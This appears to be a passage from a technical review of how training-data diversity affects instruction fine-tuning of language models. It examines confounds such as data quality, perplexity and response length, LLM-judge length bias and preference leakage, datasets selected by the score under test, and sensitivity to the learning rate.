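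Using one generator keeps average quality the same across the pool, but subsets drawn from it may still differ. Sampling equally from all clusters brings in more examples from the sparse ones, which may contain harder problems or more mistakes. Growing a subset from a few seed examples can repeat the seeds' flaws in many new examples. Grading a sample of solutions from each subset would show whether their quality differs.

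Yang and colleagues ran each single source only once, to limit the influence of any differences in quality from the pool. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li and colleagues checked the effect of quality more directly by training models on the original, lower-quality responses as well as on new responses from one model. The models trained on the original responses did clearly worse overall, but their performance still rose with token variety.

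Another approach is to measure quality and diversity separately. Wang, Manole and colleagues generated maths problems from seed data that contained different shares of the GSM8K training set. The accuracy of the tuned models correlated strongly with their diversity measure. Its correlation with fidelity, or how closely the generated text resembles the reference data, was −0.67 (p = 0.099). They take the lack of significance as a sign that their metrics separate the two properties. This is weak evidence, because the p-value implies only seven datasets, and with so few even a correlation of 0.75 would barely be significant. The fully synthetic dataset with the widest range of seeds beat the original GSM8K training set, and did so again with a larger student model, which is better evidence that diversity mattered.

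Perplexity, also measured inside a language model, is a rival explanation for a diversity score's success. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on code, maths and general data. Perplexity consistently predicted how well fine-tuning worked, often better than the superficial similarity between training data and benchmark. If low-perplexity text trains better models and also scores differently on diversity, a diversity score could predict results because it correlates with perplexity.

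Jung and colleagues' figures make this unlikely for G-Vendi. A confound can fully explain a correlation only if it predicts performance at least as well as the diversity score does. If it predicts less well, the partial correlation can't fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{r_{dp}^2-r_{qp}^2}{1-r_{qp}^2}},$$

whatever the correlation between the confound and diversity. On unseen maths benchmarks, G-Vendi had a rank correlation of 0.899 with performance and average perplexity had −0.631, so at least 0.83 remains. The inference task gives the same minimum. This rules out average perplexity in the small proxy model as the main explanation, though not perplexity in another model or a nonlinear effect.

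Response length could explain the link between token entropy and performance, because length predicted performance better than entropy did. Only the length-controlled run is evidence against length as the full explanation.

### Length

Text length affects both the diversity score and the student. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) concludes that diversity scores aren't meaningfully comparable between texts of different length, and recommends reporting the length next to every score. Li and colleagues cite it for the compression ratio in *From Macro to Micro*.

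The simplest remedy is to cut every text to the length of the shortest one. Yang and colleagues do something similar when they sample 30 tokens for the type-token ratio and limit their vectors to 256 tokens. But cutting hides any repetition near the end of long texts, and adding a shorter source means recomputing every other score.

*Diverse, not Short* (2025) proposes comparing each text only with others of the same length. Its method collects diversity scores for many texts at each length, splits the scores for that length into ten equal groups, and scores a new text by the group it falls into. For instance, a 100-token story with 70 per cent distinct words might fall in the third group for its length, while a 400-token story with 50 per cent falls in the eighth. The longer story would then count as more diverse, despite its lower share of distinct words.

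The method applies to semantic as well as lexical measures, and to length bias in either direction. Most diversity metrics favour short texts, but DSI, a semantic metric, favours long ones. Researchers could adapt the method to whole datasets by comparing each one with random datasets that have the same distribution of response lengths, but none of the main studies does this.

### Judges

Length can also influence the result through the judge. To allow for GPT-4's preference for longer answers, Wang and colleagues use a rough correction in one of their charts, which divides the win rate by the average answer length. Applying the same division to their selection experiments gives the following win rates per 100 tokens:

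| Selection | Alpaca | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.0 | 26.8 |
| Normalised gradients | 25.0 | 26.7 |
| Raw gradients | 23.5 | 27.4 |
| Longest responses | 25.7 | 24.4 |
| All data | 23.1 | 29.8 |

After the length correction, raw gradients, which had by far the worst win rate on Alpaca, beat random selection there. On UltraChat, choosing the longest responses drops from joint first to last. The correction is too crude to trust in detail, since it assumes that doubling an answer's length should double its wins. But if the ranking depends this much on how one treats length, small differences in raw win rates shouldn't count for much.

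Current benchmarks have better corrections for length and style. *T-SHIRT* (2025), a data-selection study, reports a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a style-controlled win rate on Arena-Hard, as the benchmarks' creators advise.

These adjustments don't remove a judge's preference for models trained on its own writing. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write responses to the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of each student model on each set of responses, then had the three models that wrote the responses judge the students against each other.

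The leakage score measures how much more often a student wins when the judge is the model that generated its training data. If a student trained on GPT-4o's data beats one trained on Gemini's data 60 per cent of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 40 per cent with Gemini as judge, its average win rate is 50 per cent, and its win rate with GPT-4o as judge is 20 per cent higher than that average. The score averages this excess over both students.

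| Generators and judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Qwen-2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

A score of 28.7 per cent means that the same student wins about 64 per cent of comparisons with one judge and 36 per cent with the other. This gap is larger than most effects of diversity in this field. But every large score involves Gemini, and GPT-4o and Llama show almost no bias toward their own students when compared with each other. Perhaps those two models rate similar answers highly.

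This bias matters most when different models or people wrote the datasets. GPT-4 judged every model in the NovelSum experiment. ShareGPT contains responses from ChatGPT and Alpaca those from another OpenAI model, while company employees wrote Dolly. GPT-4 may therefore have given the Dolly-trained model a lower score partly because of its style. The nine published datasets behind the log determinant result have the same problem.

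In *From Macro to Micro*, the judge also wrote all the training responses. If it prefers its own style, that should raise the scores of all the datasets by a similar amount, including the baseline's. This preference would create a false trend only if more varied responses also taught the student to imitate the judge more closely. The judge's agreement with other judges makes that unlikely.

### Datasets built with the score under test

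Yang and colleagues observe that each metric tends to favour datasets selected by its own criterion. This can distort a comparison even if every score is equally valid. Suppose that performance is the sum of two unrelated aspects of diversity, A and B, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. If researchers select datasets so that A has a standard deviation of 2 and B has 1, the correlations with performance are

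$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{4+1+1}}\approx0.82\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{\sqrt{4+1+1}}\approx0.41.$$

Both aspects matter equally, but A looks twice as good because the datasets vary more along it.

A single selection strategy can greatly change how well a diversity measure correlates with performance. Across the five LLaMA selections from the pool and the Farthest sets, which also contain no added duplicates, the correlation with performance is 0.74 for NovelSum and −0.07 for cosine distance. Adding NovelSelect, the method that searches for high NovelSum, raises these to 0.89 and 0.48. Cosine distance goes from useless to moderately good because NovelSelect scores high on both measures and had the best performance. Yang and colleagues were right to leave NovelSelect out of their correlations.

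Excluding that dataset doesn't fully solve the problem, because several of the others were selected using the student's hidden states. Jung and colleagues reduced the problem by building their subsets from both gradients and embeddings, though an uneven split between the two could still favour one of them. In the Feature Activation Coverage study, the top-scoring dataset came from a method designed to raise that score, and the score also used information about the target task that the measures it was compared with did not.

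The cleanest solution is to build the datasets without using any of the representations being compared, for example by varying the sources, topics or number of seed problems. The DiverseReason and DiversePersona datasets come close to this.

### Training settings

Most of these studies train on every dataset with the same settings, but the best settings may depend on how diverse the data are. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ for three epochs, and Li and colleagues started at $5\times10^{-6}$ and trained for four.

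In pretraining, a small change in learning rate can reverse which of two datasets gives better results. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a large web collection with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. They trained a small GPT-2 model on each at two similar learning rates, both typical in practice. The original collection gave better results on validation loss and on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the deduplicated version did better on both at the slightly higher rate. They suggest that data with more near-duplicates favour smaller learning rates.

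Their explanation extends the approximation behind gradient diversity. For a single training step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in validation loss is roughly

$$-\eta\,a+\frac{\eta^2}{2}h,$$

where $a$ is the dot product of the training and validation gradients, and $h$ measures how sharply the validation loss curves along the training gradient. Suppose that dataset 1 has $a=4$ and $h=600$, and dataset 2 has $a=3$ and $h=200$. At a learning rate of 0.002, they lower the loss by 0.0068 and 0.0056, so dataset 1 is better. At 0.008, they lower it by 0.0128 and 0.0176, and dataset 2 is better. The argument for comparing gradients uses only the first term, so it is most reliable when the learning rate is small.

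Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend using very small learning rates to rank datasets. Across 23 pretraining datasets, this raised the rank correlation between a small model and a larger, carefully tuned one to above 0.95. This method may not work as well for instruction tuning, where the student has to change its behaviour noticeably before a judge can rate it. Repeating the fine-tuning at two or three learning rates would be a more practical way to check whether the diversity scores keep their order.

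The best length of training can also depend on the outcome measure. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the best stopping point by validation loss was about two epochs, but a judge rated models as equally good or better after eight. The judge also rated two optimisers as level, although one did better on every dataset in a test of following exact instructions. A study that measures loss, like the one on Distinct-5, could therefore reach a different conclusion about a diversity score from a study that uses a judge, even with identical data and students.

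Results also vary with the pool, the number of examples selected and the benchmark. In *Chasing Random* (2024), Diddee and Ippolito found that selection methods that do well with one combination of these can do worse than random sampling with another. They also point out that selecting the data often costs more than fine-tuning on all of it. They expect selection to be more reliable when the test tasks are known in advance, because general instruction following involves too many abilities for any one set of benchmarks to cover.
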